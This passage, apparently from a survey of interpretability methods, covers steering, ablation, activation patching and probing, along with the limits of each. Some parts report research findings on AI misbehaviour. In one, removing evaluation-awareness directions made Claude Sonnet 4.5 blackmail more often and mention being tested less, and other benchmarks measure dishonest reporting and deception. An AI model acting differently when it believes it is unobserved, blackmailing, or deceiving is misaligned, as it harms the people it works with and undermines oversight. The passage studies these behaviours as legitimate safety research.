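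Increasing the steering strength can quickly make a model's answers incoherent. In open-ended tests of the preference direction, at most 4% of answers were incoherent at strengths up to 0.05, but the share rose to 11% at 0.07 and 97% at 0.10. A range that works for one task may therefore be unsafe for another. Coherent text also doesn't guarantee that the model is in a normal state, since behaviour can become strange well before grammar does. This is one possible explanation for why the strongly "angry" model gave away its own leverage.

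Steering by small amounts does not fully solve the problem, because steering can also create unusual combinations, like the activation (4, 7) in the first toy example. A strong signal of desperation might never occur while a model processes a relaxed request for a recipe unless someone adds it.

Researchers can compare the steered projection with its range in ordinary text. The activation capping used with the Assistant Axis sets its threshold from such a range, although it can still produce unusual combinations of activations. Researchers can also estimate the effect from the slope at small steering strengths instead of the largest change they can produce. If steering raises cheating from 20% to 22% within the natural range and to 60% far outside it, the 2-point rise is the better estimate of how much natural variation along the direction matters. The larger effect may still be useful for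 controlling the model. For example, a developer trying to suppress blackmail might accept an unnatural state as long as the model still works.

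## Removing a direction or swapping activations

Steering can show that a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, but the model may not rely on that direction without steering. Removing the direction tests whether it does. If a model cheats because of a state that a "desperation" direction encodes, removing that direction from its activations should make it cheat less.

Ablation removes the activation a model has produced along a direction, whereas steering adds to it. In the earlier toy model, steering estimates k, the effect of the score s on the behaviour y. Ablation sets s to zero, which changes y by −ks and so removes the direction's contribution in that run. A direction with a large k can still contribute little if s stays near zero in ordinary text.

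The two tests always agree about k in that linear model, but they can disagree in real models, which are not linear. Suppose a model refuses a request when x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, and that a dangerous request sets both values to 1 while a harmless one sets both to 0. Steering x₁ from 0 to 1 makes the model refuse the harmless request, so x₁ is sufficient for refusal. Removing x₁ during the dangerous request leaves x₂ at 1, and the model still refuses, so x₁ is not necessary. If the model instead refuses only when both values are at least 1, x₁ is necessary but not sufficient, because removing it stops the refusal but steering it alone does not cause one.

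A model can also compensate for a removal. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that some components of language models normally do nothing for a task but take over when another component fails. When this happens, ablating a component has no effect even though the model was using it.

Removing a direction can wrongly appear to confirm a measure if it damages the model. The direction usually carries information besides the state being measured, so a model without it may stop cheating because it can no longer write working code. A drop in cheating is therefore evidence for the measure only if the model keeps its ability on tasks that should not need the state, and if removing the same number of random directions reduces cheating less.

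### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used removal to test whether a model uses the information a probe can read. They studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. For each grammatical property, they trained a linear classifier to read it from the activations that feed BERT's word prediction. They removed the directions the classifier used, trained another classifier on what remained, and repeated this until no classifier beat always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

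In the main comparison, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at 94%. All figures in the table except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
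| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could identify where phrases begin and end far better than chance, yet BERT predicted words just as well without this information. Across the six properties tested, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in word-prediction accuracy after removing the property was close to zero (p = 0.87). Elazar and colleagues concluded that high probe accuracy does not mean that the model uses the information.

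The phrase results support this conclusion better than the correlation does. Probe accuracy for types of name is high mainly because one label covers 86% of the words. Subtracting the accuracy of always guessing the most common label from each property's probe accuracy raises the rank correlation in the same table to 0.77. Both correlations are uncertain because they are based on only six properties, and more directions were removed for properties with more labels.

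The random control matters most in the first row. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions lowered it almost as much, because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions. For the 45 parts of speech, the targeted removal lowered accuracy by 44 points more than the random one.

The team also checked whether the removal had taken out more than the property. They gave the model the removed labels as extra input and retrained the later layers. Word-prediction accuracy recovered from 12.3% to 92.7% for the 45 parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information.

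The information a model uses can also depend on the task. When the team hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about the starts and ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. These small effects suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when it has to infer a word.

### Erasing a concept with less damage

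Deciding whether a word starts a phrase is a yes-or-no question, yet the procedure removed 36 directions to erase the answer. One is enough to defeat a linear probe. If the activations of both classes have the same average, logistic regression can do no better than ignore them. Ablating the difference of means d, with unit direction v, makes the averages equal:

d − (v · d) v = 0

Removing 44 directions, instead of 585, is enough to make the average activations of 45 classes equal. Later erasure methods, such as LEACE, build on this fact and calculate the smallest change to the activations that makes these averages equal. They remove less unrelated information, so a change in behaviour is easier to interpret.

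Even perfect linear erasure can leave information about the concept in the activations. Suppose one class has the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so logistic regression learns nothing, but multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for the first class and −1 for the second. A later layer could do a similar calculation and make the concept linearly readable again. Researchers therefore need to check later layers, preferably with non-linear probes as well.

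### Activation patching and a dormant pathway

Ablation sets a projection to zero, which it may seldom be in ordinary text. Activation patching uses a value from another run of the model instead. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores an activation, and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the activation probably carries information about the landmark. To patch a single direction v from prompt A into prompt B, one replaces only the projection:

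h_B → h_B + (p_A − p_B) v, where p_A = v · h_A and p_B = v · h_B

The new projection is one that the model really produces, but the activation as a whole may not be. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can mislead. Take an activation with two coordinates. The first differs between prompts A and B, but no later part of the model reads it, so they call it disconnected. The second would change the output, but it has the same value for both prompts, so they call it dormant. Let h_A = (1, 0) and h_B = (−1, 0), and let the output equal the second coordinate. Now patch along the diagonal:

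v = (1/√2, 1/√2)

p_A − p_B = 1/√2 − (−1/√2) = √2

h_B → (−1, 0) + √2 v = (0, 1)

Patching the diagonal raises the output from 0 to 1, as it would if that direction normally carried the difference between the prompts to the output, but neither coordinate does this. Patching the first coordinate alone gives (1, 0), whose output is still 0, and patching the second alone changes nothing because its value is the same for both prompts. Patching the diagonal changes the output because the direction combines the first coordinate, which differs between the prompts, with the second, which affects the output.

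Ablation has the same weakness. Removing the diagonal from h_A gives (0.5, −0.5), so the output falls from 0 to −0.5, and a researcher might conclude that the model needed the direction. The diagonal would also meet the requirement to both read and steer well, since it separates the prompts and changes the output. The researcher also has to check that the part of the direction that affects the output varies in ordinary runs.

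Makelov and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 Small. Their test sentences name two people, mention one of them again as the giver of something, and stop just before the receiver's name. The model normally prefers the right name, the one that has appeared only once. Although earlier research had found that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes little to this choice, the team searched the block's hidden units for a direction that would make the model favour the wrong name when patched. They then did the same in the residual stream. In the table, a loss of 100% means the model on average no longer prefers the right name.

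| What the team patched | Loss of preference for the right name | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A single direction in the block had a much larger effect than the whole block, and most of that effect disappeared without the disconnected part. The block compresses 3,072 hidden values into 768, so at least 2,304 of its hidden dimensions cannot affect its output, and many directions can include a disconnected part. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues argue that patching there is less prone to the problem. This is reassuring for internal measures because most of them come from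 the residual stream.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the algebra but object to the word "illusion". Prompts move activations in many directions, which may include dimensions that later layers ignore, so a faithful representation will often lie partly in those dimensions.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a small network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x. The third value carries the signal. They take its direction, (0, 0, 1), and remove the part that cannot affect the output, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. A test based on this kind of loss would wrongly reject the third value.

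The figure of 1.8 depends on using the remainder at its shortened length. The patching formula requires a unit vector, and patching along the rescaled remainder changes (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8), so the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The good direction and the misleading one, (1, 1, 0)/√2, then both pass the test because their remainders point the same way. This supports the broader point that a disconnected part is not enough to identify an illusion. Makelov and colleagues also call the distinction artificial in this example because rotating the hidden coordinates can swap the two roles. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix separate components of the model.

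The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 result. Wu and colleagues count a direction that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and report rates of around 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that several components usually share a signal, so three directions that each remove half of the preference could together reverse it.

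Neither argument explains why patching one direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole block. The block might contain two opposing effects that cancel in normal runs. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that so many blocks would contain such pairs, while Wu and colleagues would regard a confirmed case as a discovery about the network's structure. On either reading, the patch alone does not show that the direction affects behaviour in a normal run.

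### When addition works and removal does not

*The Steerable Self* compares interventions on the Big Five personality traits in small Llama models. Adding a difference-of-means direction raised average judge scores by about 25% at the best layer and gave the most consistent results for both high and low levels of a trait. Ablation and steering along a trained probe's weights did not reliably change behaviour, although all three methods peaked at the same layers.

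The directions seem sufficient to change how a model expresses personality, but this does not show that its ordinary personality depends on them. The model may also represent the trait elsewhere, or the projection may already be close to zero in ordinary answers. An average score can also hide a real effect of ablation. If two answers have projections of −1 and +1, ablation moves both to 0, which removes the difference between them without changing the average. For a trait with two ends, researchers should therefore test whether ablation makes answers to different prompts more alike.

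Removal can succeed for other behaviours. Researchers have found, for example, that removing a single direction changes whether models refuse requests.

A null result from removing a direction is informative only if the test could have detected an effect. Researchers can show that it could by confirming that probes no longer detect the trait in later layers, and that removing something the behaviour is known to need changes the behaviour. Even then, the null result shows only that the behaviour doesn't require that direction under these conditions. The model may still have the trait, and the score may still track it.

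Strong negative steering is not a substitute for ablation. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied features related to the assistant and to role-played characters in a small Gemma model. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many learned directions with strengths of zero or more. To suppress a feature, they subtracted its direction, scaled to twice the feature's peak strength, from the activation at every token. Where the feature was inactive, this pushed the activation far below zero along that direction, although the autoencoder never gives a feature negative strength. The experiment therefore shows the effect of pushing against a feature, which may differ from the effect of removing it.

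### Removal tests of a "global workspace"

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) use swaps and removal to support a much broader claim. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many brain processes can read from. The researchers argue that Claude models have a small set of representations with similar functions. The models can report these representations and reason with them, while much other processing goes on without them. The researchers take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

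The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. The lens estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the model's chance of producing that token now or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The J-space contains the activations that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually at most 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations.

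In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping the components along the "spider" and "ant" directions changed its answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps gave the expected new answer in 70% of trials on 50 such prompts.

To test whether the J-space was necessary for this, the team then built difference-of-means directions for the unspoken concepts and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10–15% of a direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also held the relevant J-space components at their normal values, swapping the remainder worked in only 6%. Holding components fixed during a swap handles redundancy better than deletion does. The remainder also carries the concept, but it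 affects these answers mostly through the J-space.

Other tasks did not need the J-space. For each of eight passages, the team swapped the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another, such as Spanish with French. The model then named the wrong language, and when asked for a famous author in the Spanish passage's language, it gave a French one. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. This is good evidence that the swap was selective, because general damage would probably have harmed the continuation too.

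A broader experiment removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token. Accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell from near-perfect to almost zero under the heaviest ablation. In a test of 14 tasks, the model still did well at classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. It became much worse at translation, analogies, summaries and sonnets, falling below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps. The team attributes this to the text taking over the J-space's role.

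Ablation might also produce this pattern by interfering with the words the model would say later, as well as with its reasoning. The tasks on which performance held up mostly let the model choose from given options or copy from the prompt, while many of those on which it fell require new words. J-lens directions by definition promote words that the model might say later, and the team left in only those for the ten most likely next tokens. The maths result is evidence against this being the full explanation, since written steps require more words.

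As a control, the team removed ten random directions, but these probably make up less of the activation than the ten most active J-lens directions. Removing equally active directions from outside the J-space would be a fairer test.

The best-controlled removal involved attention heads, the parts of an attention block that move information between tokens. The team used only the model's weights to pick out the 1% of heads in the middle layers that best copy J-space content. They then injected a concept into the activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Switching off these heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. Switching off the selected heads changed the most likely next token in ordinary text at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

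Together, these tests show that the model depends on the J-space for some uses of information and much less for others, which reading the J-space could not show. This supports a workspace in the functional sense. It does not establish the separate processors and recurrent loops that the theory describes in the brain, and the team does not claim them. The prediction that "automatic" tasks survive is also hard to test, because the team cannot yet say in advance which tasks are automatic and suggests that independence from the J-space could define the term. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, note in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Anthropic's report was still changing during their discussions, partly in response to their queries.

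### Removing named concepts

Gurnee and colleagues also asked three Claude models to narrate their stream of consciousness. Ablating the J-space made the answers more mechanical and greatly reduced language about experience, while other disturbances of the same size left such language near its usual level. But ablation had the same effect when the models described another person's experience. "Thinking" was among the top ten J-lens tokens at 58% of the measured positions and layers, so the ablation often removed the concepts that the judge was looking for. The result shows that experiential language depends on the J-space, but not whether the reports describe an internal state accurately.

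To study evaluation awareness, the team reused the scenario in which an email assistant can blackmail an executive. They removed 28 directions for tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

The first change is unsurprising, because the removed directions promote the words that a model would use to describe a test. The blackmail result is stronger evidence, since none of those words relates to threats. It fits the claim that recognising a test had restrained the model, although the model still declined to blackmail in 93% of runs. Removing equally active directions for unrelated concepts would show whether the increase in blackmail is specific to evaluation awareness.

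In a final experiment with a better comparison, the team trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when asked, then tested its honesty without asking for reflections. On a task where the model had to report on work containing a fabricated bug, training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22, but left the model without this training at 0.25. General damage from the removal should have affected both models, so the improvement probably depended on these directions.

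On a second benchmark, where the system prompt contained a hidden instruction to deceive, the same kind of removal raised the deception score from 0.05 to 0.23 in the trained model and from 0.38 to 0.48 in the untrained model. More than half of the trained model's 0.18 increase could therefore be a general effect of the removal, which testing only the trained model would not have revealed.

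## Directions that predict behaviour but do not change it

Scores along a direction may separate new prompts well even though adding that direction to the activations hardly changes the output. Researchers have called such directions "read-only" or epiphenomenal, meaning they are by-products with no effect of their own. A failed steering experiment alone rarely supports these labels, partly because the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best direction for steering it, even when the model uses the concept.

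### The best probe and the best steering direction

Sadeghi and Becker compared the two uses along a continuous family of directions, in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ d, rescaled to length 1

Here d is the difference of means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies among texts of the same class and which coordinates vary together. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number the researcher chooses. When λ is small, the formula corrects strongly for variation within the classes, as a good classifier does. As λ grows, the correction becomes negligible and the direction approaches that of the difference of means.

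For truthfulness, they tested how well each direction separated true from false answers, and how much steering along it favoured the true answer over the most probable false one. For sentiment, they scored reviews and measured how steering changed the odds of positive over negative words after "Overall, the experience was". Because stronger steering increases the effect of any direction, they compared directions at the strength where each changed next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same small amount.

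In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, with λ set near the average variance of a coordinate within a class. The difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times that variance, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means. When the comparison was repeated at ten layers, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of the Llama model, where steering with the difference of means had almost no effect.

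For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, but a direction between the two did 27% to 56% better. When the team built the directions from the same short prompts that they steered, this gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The best probes then had a larger λ than before, and the direction with λ at the average within-class variance had only 22% to 54% of the effect of the difference of means.

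A similar change to the truthfulness prompts had the opposite result in Gemma. A direction near the best probe steered 1.3 times as strongly as the difference of means, mainly because the difference of means had lost two thirds of its effect. Prediction and steering therefore consistently favour different directions, but the difference of means does not always steer best. The gap also depends on the concept. For questions that a model cannot answer correctly, steering along the probe made Qwen and Gemma say "I don't know" about as often as steering along the difference of means did.

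### Filters and patterns

Sadeghi and Becker explain the gap using a 2014 result by Haufe and colleagues on brain recordings. A probe's weights (the filter) have to cancel noise as well as detect the concept, so their direction can differ greatly from the pattern, which is the direction in which the concept moves activations.

Suppose that activations have two coordinates, and average (1, 0) for the trait texts and (0, 0) for the contrast texts. The classes differ only in the first coordinate. Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9, so they tend to rise and fall together. For normally distributed activations, the best classifier is

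Σ⁻¹ d = (1, −0.9) / 0.19

It gives a large negative weight to a coordinate in which the classes do not differ. That coordinate contains nearly the same noise as the first one, so subtracting 0.9 times its value removes most of the noise. The score's variance falls from 1 to 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19 while the difference between the classes remains 1, so the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.95.

To recover the pattern, one multiplies the filter by the covariance matrix:

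Σ (1, −0.9) = (1 − 0.81, 0.9 − 0.9) = (0.19, 0)

This points along the first coordinate, as the difference of means does. A large probe weight on a coordinate therefore does not show that the concept changes that coordinate.

Steering along the filter lowers the second coordinate, and the result depends on how later layers use that coordinate. The table below shows how a step of length 1 changes three possible outputs, where x₁ and x₂ are the two coordinates.

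| Output | Step along the difference of means | Step along the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.74 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 0.07 |
| x₁ + 2x₂ | 1 | −0.59 |

In all three cases, the classifier detects the trait equally well, and the model's behaviour varies with the trait, because its output is higher on average for texts that have it. But steering along the classifier's direction can work well, have almost no effect or have the opposite effect.

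Sadeghi and Becker checked how much of their result the angle between filter and pattern explains. If only the component along the difference of means changes the output, the cosine between that direction and the probe's should predict the probe's steering effect once the permitted strength is known. For truthfulness, with λ set to the average within-class variance, they predicted an effect 33% to 38% as large as that of the difference of means. The measured values were 21% in Llama, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. They also predicted the best steering directions correctly in all six cases. The angle therefore explains much of the result, though not all of it in Gemma.

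Anyone testing whether a probe's concept affects behaviour should therefore steer along the probe's pattern as well as its weights. Of the four studies below, only the one on gambling steered along a difference of means. The other three used fitted weights, so steering could have failed because those weights acted as a filter.

### Personality in forced choices

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. The questionnaire measures extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. They then gave the model each character's explanations of its answers as a persona, recorded the model's activations, and fitted a regression that predicts each trait score from those activations. The resulting directions cleanly separated adjectives that fit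 a trait from adjectives that contradict it.

In the steering test, the model chose five of ten statements about itself, such as "I am the life of the party" and "I have little to say". Steering along the extraversion direction moved its choices from introverted to extraverted statements. When the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no effect at any strength. Steering also seemed to have little effect on answers to open-ended questions, but Frising and Balcells inspected these answers without scoring them.

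The direction can affect behaviour, because it changed choices when the prompt contained no character description. The researchers added it only at the last token of the prompt, so the model could still use the description from the earlier tokens. The result shows that a written persona can outweigh this form of steering. It is weaker evidence about whether the model's ordinary personality depends on the direction.

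The study also tested detection and steering with different directions, although both sets have the same trait names. The adjective test used directions fitted at the last token of the prompt, which did not steer reliably. Directions fitted to the average over the prompt steered most reliably.

### The intended audience

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained probes for six states, including evaluation awareness, perceived risk and the expertise of the audience. Each probe was built from 200 pairs of prompts that ask the same question with different instructions. For audience expertise, one instruction asked for a technical explanation for a PhD researcher, and the other for a simple explanation for a five-year-old. The probe distinguished the two with at least 99% accuracy in Qwen models with 30 and 235 billion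 parameters. Steering along the probe's weights changed the audience score of the answers by less than 0.05, while steering along the direction for computational effort changed the effort score by 0.44 in the 30-billion-parameter model. The team concluded that models encode the audience but do not act on it.

Their own examples contradict the second half of that conclusion, because they show the model acting on information about its audience. Asked the same question about a Martian meteorite, the largest model wrote 5,927 tokens for the researcher and 784 for the child, with very different vocabulary. The steering result shows only that adding this direction did not reproduce the effect.

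The test conditions may also have made an effect harder to detect. The team built the audience direction from general-knowledge questions but steered the model on school maths problems, which leave less room to adapt to a reader. They added a vector of length 1, which may be small. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that Sadeghi and Becker used, activations at a middle layer had a length of about 40, so such a vector would be only 2.5% as long. When Li and colleagues added all six directions at once and tested the largest model on 16 factual questions, its audience score rose by 0.85, the biggest change in that experiment. Any of the other five directions could have caused this rise, but it is still a reason to doubt that the audience direction is "inert".

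Steering towards evaluation awareness made the 14- and 30-billion-parameter models write more informally, the opposite of what the team had expected. They attribute this to a mismatch between the direction and the behavioural score. A filter can reverse an effect, as in the last row of the toy example, so steering along the difference of means would be a useful check. Without that check, the reversal counts against the predicted link between the direction and behaviour.

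The six weight vectors, or filters, were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of at most 0.25 in magnitude, and the team took this as evidence of six independent states. But the corresponding patterns, measured as differences of means, had a great deal in common, since a single component accounted for 68% to 97% of their variance.

### Paper losses and realised losses

The economist Alex Imas found in 2016 that people take more risk after a paper loss, which they could still win back, and less after a realised loss, which they have already paid. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested whether language models represent this difference and act on it. They computed a difference-of-means direction in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, using 756 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt described an outcome as open and the other described it as settled.

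The settled version scored higher on the direction in 91% of 756 new pairs, and in 81% of 324 pairs that also asked the model for a gambling or investment decision. Across the prompts, each one-standard-deviation increase in score was associated with a wager 84 Swiss francs higher, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. After Walsh and Barkett controlled for the subject, the amount and other features of the prompts, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Within pairs, the difference in score correlated at only 0.07 with the difference in wager. The direction therefore detects what the prompt describes, but predicts almost nothing about the decision beyond what other features of the prompt explain.

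Steering did not change the decision either. The median change in the wager was zero at every strength. The average wager rose by 7.24 francs at a strength of +50 and by 11.80 at −50, so the part of the effect that depends on the sign is about (7.24 − 11.80) / 2 = −2.3 francs, and the part common to both signs is about 9.5. If strength and score use the same unit, the largest strength, 150, was probably not too small, because the settled and open versions of the prompts that asked for a decision differed by an average of 137 on the score.

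This experiment may not have been able to detect an effect. As a check, Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each scenario as paper or realised. Steering by +100 raised the share of "realised" labels from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering by −100 lowered it to 12.0%. Both changes had the expected sign, but across all settings the model recognised only 17% of the realised scenarios. The check also used a slightly different direction, and some of its prompts repeated the instruction by mistake.

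The behavioural results also do not establish how Gemma's own wagers depend on whether an outcome is settled, because they combine 25 models. Across those models, realised losses tended to raise wagers, contrary to the human pattern. If Gemma's wagers do not depend on whether an outcome is settled, intervening on even a perfect measure of that distinction should not change them, and the null result would be no evidence against the measure.

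### Responses to a planted error

Whereas the three studies above detect what a prompt says, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) uses probes to predict what a model will do. Jia and Mu took correct written solutions by Gemma-2-9B, altered one step, cut off everything after it, and had the model continue. The model then ignored the error, corrected it openly, or followed it to a wrong answer. Probes on activations around the altered step predicted the outcome well above chance.

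Part of the early success came from the labels. A probe reached 99.9% accuracy with labels from a keyword rule, but the same kind of probe reached 75.0% on the same activations with labels from a judge model. Jia and Mu attribute the difference to the keyword labels, which partly reflected how they had altered the step.

In 11,556 steered continuations, adding a single probe direction did not switch the model from one response to another at any layer or strength tested. A combination of eight directions changed the response in about 25% of the cases where the model had followed the error, but had no effect where it had ignored the error. The model openly corrected the error in too few cases to judge the effect there.

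The probes may mostly detect how hard the task is. The model followed the error in 3.9% of continuations on school maths, 22.3% on a broad knowledge test and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, so a probe that detected the harder tasks would predict the response to some extent. Adding its direction would not make the model less able to solve an easy problem, so it probably would not change the response. However, steering with eight directions partly succeeded, which suggests that steering can affect at least some of the relevant activity.

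### Why a readable direction may not steer

Such results have several possible explanations besides the use of a filter. The direction may be a by-product. With the planted errors, for example, task difficulty could raise the score and separately determine the response. Similarly, Elazar and colleagues found that BERT predicted visible words just as well after they removed its information about phrase boundaries.

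The model may instead use the concept through a different direction from the one the probe found. This is plausible for audience expertise, since the instructions clearly changed the answers. Activations often contain the same information in several forms, and a probe needs only one of them to succeed.

The intervention may also be too simple or in the wrong place. Walsh and Barkett steered at one layer and only at the latest token, and they say their result applies only to this configuration. If the information has already moved to other tokens by layer 18, steering at that layer is too late. A state that involves several dimensions may need a coordinated change across them, as the eight-direction result suggests.

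Finally, the context may leave the direction little to act on. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, analyse this mathematically. They measure a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it, and approximate the effect of adding a small vector v as

change in probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Jv is the change in the score of each possible next token. The list r has a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviations σ and the correlation are computed over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability. The three factors are capacity (how much the push changes the output), responsiveness (how much room the concept has to become more probable) and alignment (whether the push raises the scores of the concept's tokens more than those of other tokens).

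If the concept's tokens have total probability P, responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)). Responsiveness is 0.5 when P is 0.5 and 0.01 when P is 0.0001, so with other factors equal, the same push changes the probability 50 times as much in the first context as in the second. Responsiveness is also low when P is close to 1. This could explain why steering had no effect once Frising and Balcells described an extraverted character, because the model may already have been almost certain which statements to choose.

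Across 50 concepts and four models, low capacity reduced a direction's effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make a direction suppress its own concept. The output was sensitive to only a few dozen of several thousand dimensions, and these changed with the context. Difference-of-means directions had 90% more capacity than random directions, while probe directions had 38% more.

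Shafran and Geva then trained probes using only the dimensions to which the output was sensitive. These probes steered 17% to 118% better than ordinary ones, depending on the model, and their detection accuracy was only 3% lower. An ordinary probe may therefore steer weakly because its training picked one of several directions that detect the concept almost equally well.

The factors should not be read as properties of a psychological state. Responsiveness is low for rare tokens partly because the same increase in score adds less probability to a rare token than to a common one. Measuring odds instead would remove much of that difference. Counting tokens that express a concept is also a poor way to measure behaviours such as cheating, because a model can cheat without mentioning it.

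### Predicting where steering will work

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a check to run before steering. The check applies the model's final step, which turns an activation into token scores, to activations from earlier layers. It then measures the share of prompts for which the correct answer already has the highest score. A high share means the concept is aligned with the output at that layer. In each of five models, the highest share at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect across 24 pairs of contrasting answers. Continents scored high and were easy to steer, while odd and even numbers scored near zero and did not respond to steering.

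The measure also helps to explain why steering fails at the wrong layer. At a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small non-linear network recovered the right answer for more than 70% of prompts in each of five kinds of task, such as arithmetic and geography. The direct conversion into tokens recovered none of the answers, and steering at that layer had no effect. Steering worked only in later layers, where the direct conversion began to succeed. The middle layer contained the information, but not in a form that adding a difference of means could use.

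The high correlations come from closely matched tasks with single-token answers. In a more varied set of tasks, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant. The check and the steering test both concern the probability of the same tokens, so some agreement between them is expected. In validity studies, choosing the layer where a direction best promotes the right word may make the test succeed by changing only the word, as happened with the answer letters in the work of Gao and colleagues. No single token stands for evaluation awareness or risk-taking, so the check is hard to apply to them.

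### Experiments that separate the explanations

A better experiment starts with prompts that change the behaviour. Suppose a model wagers 140 francs on average after paper losses and 100 after realised losses. At one layer and token, a researcher copies activations from runs with realised losses into matching runs with paper losses. They copy only the projection onto the direction, then everything except that projection, then the whole activation. The following invented averages show what each explanation predicts.

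| Copied from the realised-loss run | This direction carries the effect | Other directions carry it | Wrong layer or token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Only the projection | 104 | 138 | 139 |
| Everything except the projection | 137 | 103 | 139 |
| The whole activation | 101 | 101 | 138 |

In the first case, an earlier failure to steer probably came from the strength of the steering or from the prompts, although the researcher must also rule out the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described. In the last case, the next step is to copy activations at several layers and at all tokens. If that also has no effect, the procedure may be faulty, since the model has no other way to pass on the difference between the prompts.

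In the middle case, the direction may be a by-product, or the model may read the concept along another direction. The prompts differ in wording as well as meaning, so the wording might cause the lower wager. The researcher can search the remaining part for a direction that does change wagers, then test whether it distinguishes paper losses from realised losses in prompts with entirely different wording. If it does, the model probably uses the distinction and the first direction was the wrong one. If it follows particular phrases instead, the by-product explanation becomes more likely.

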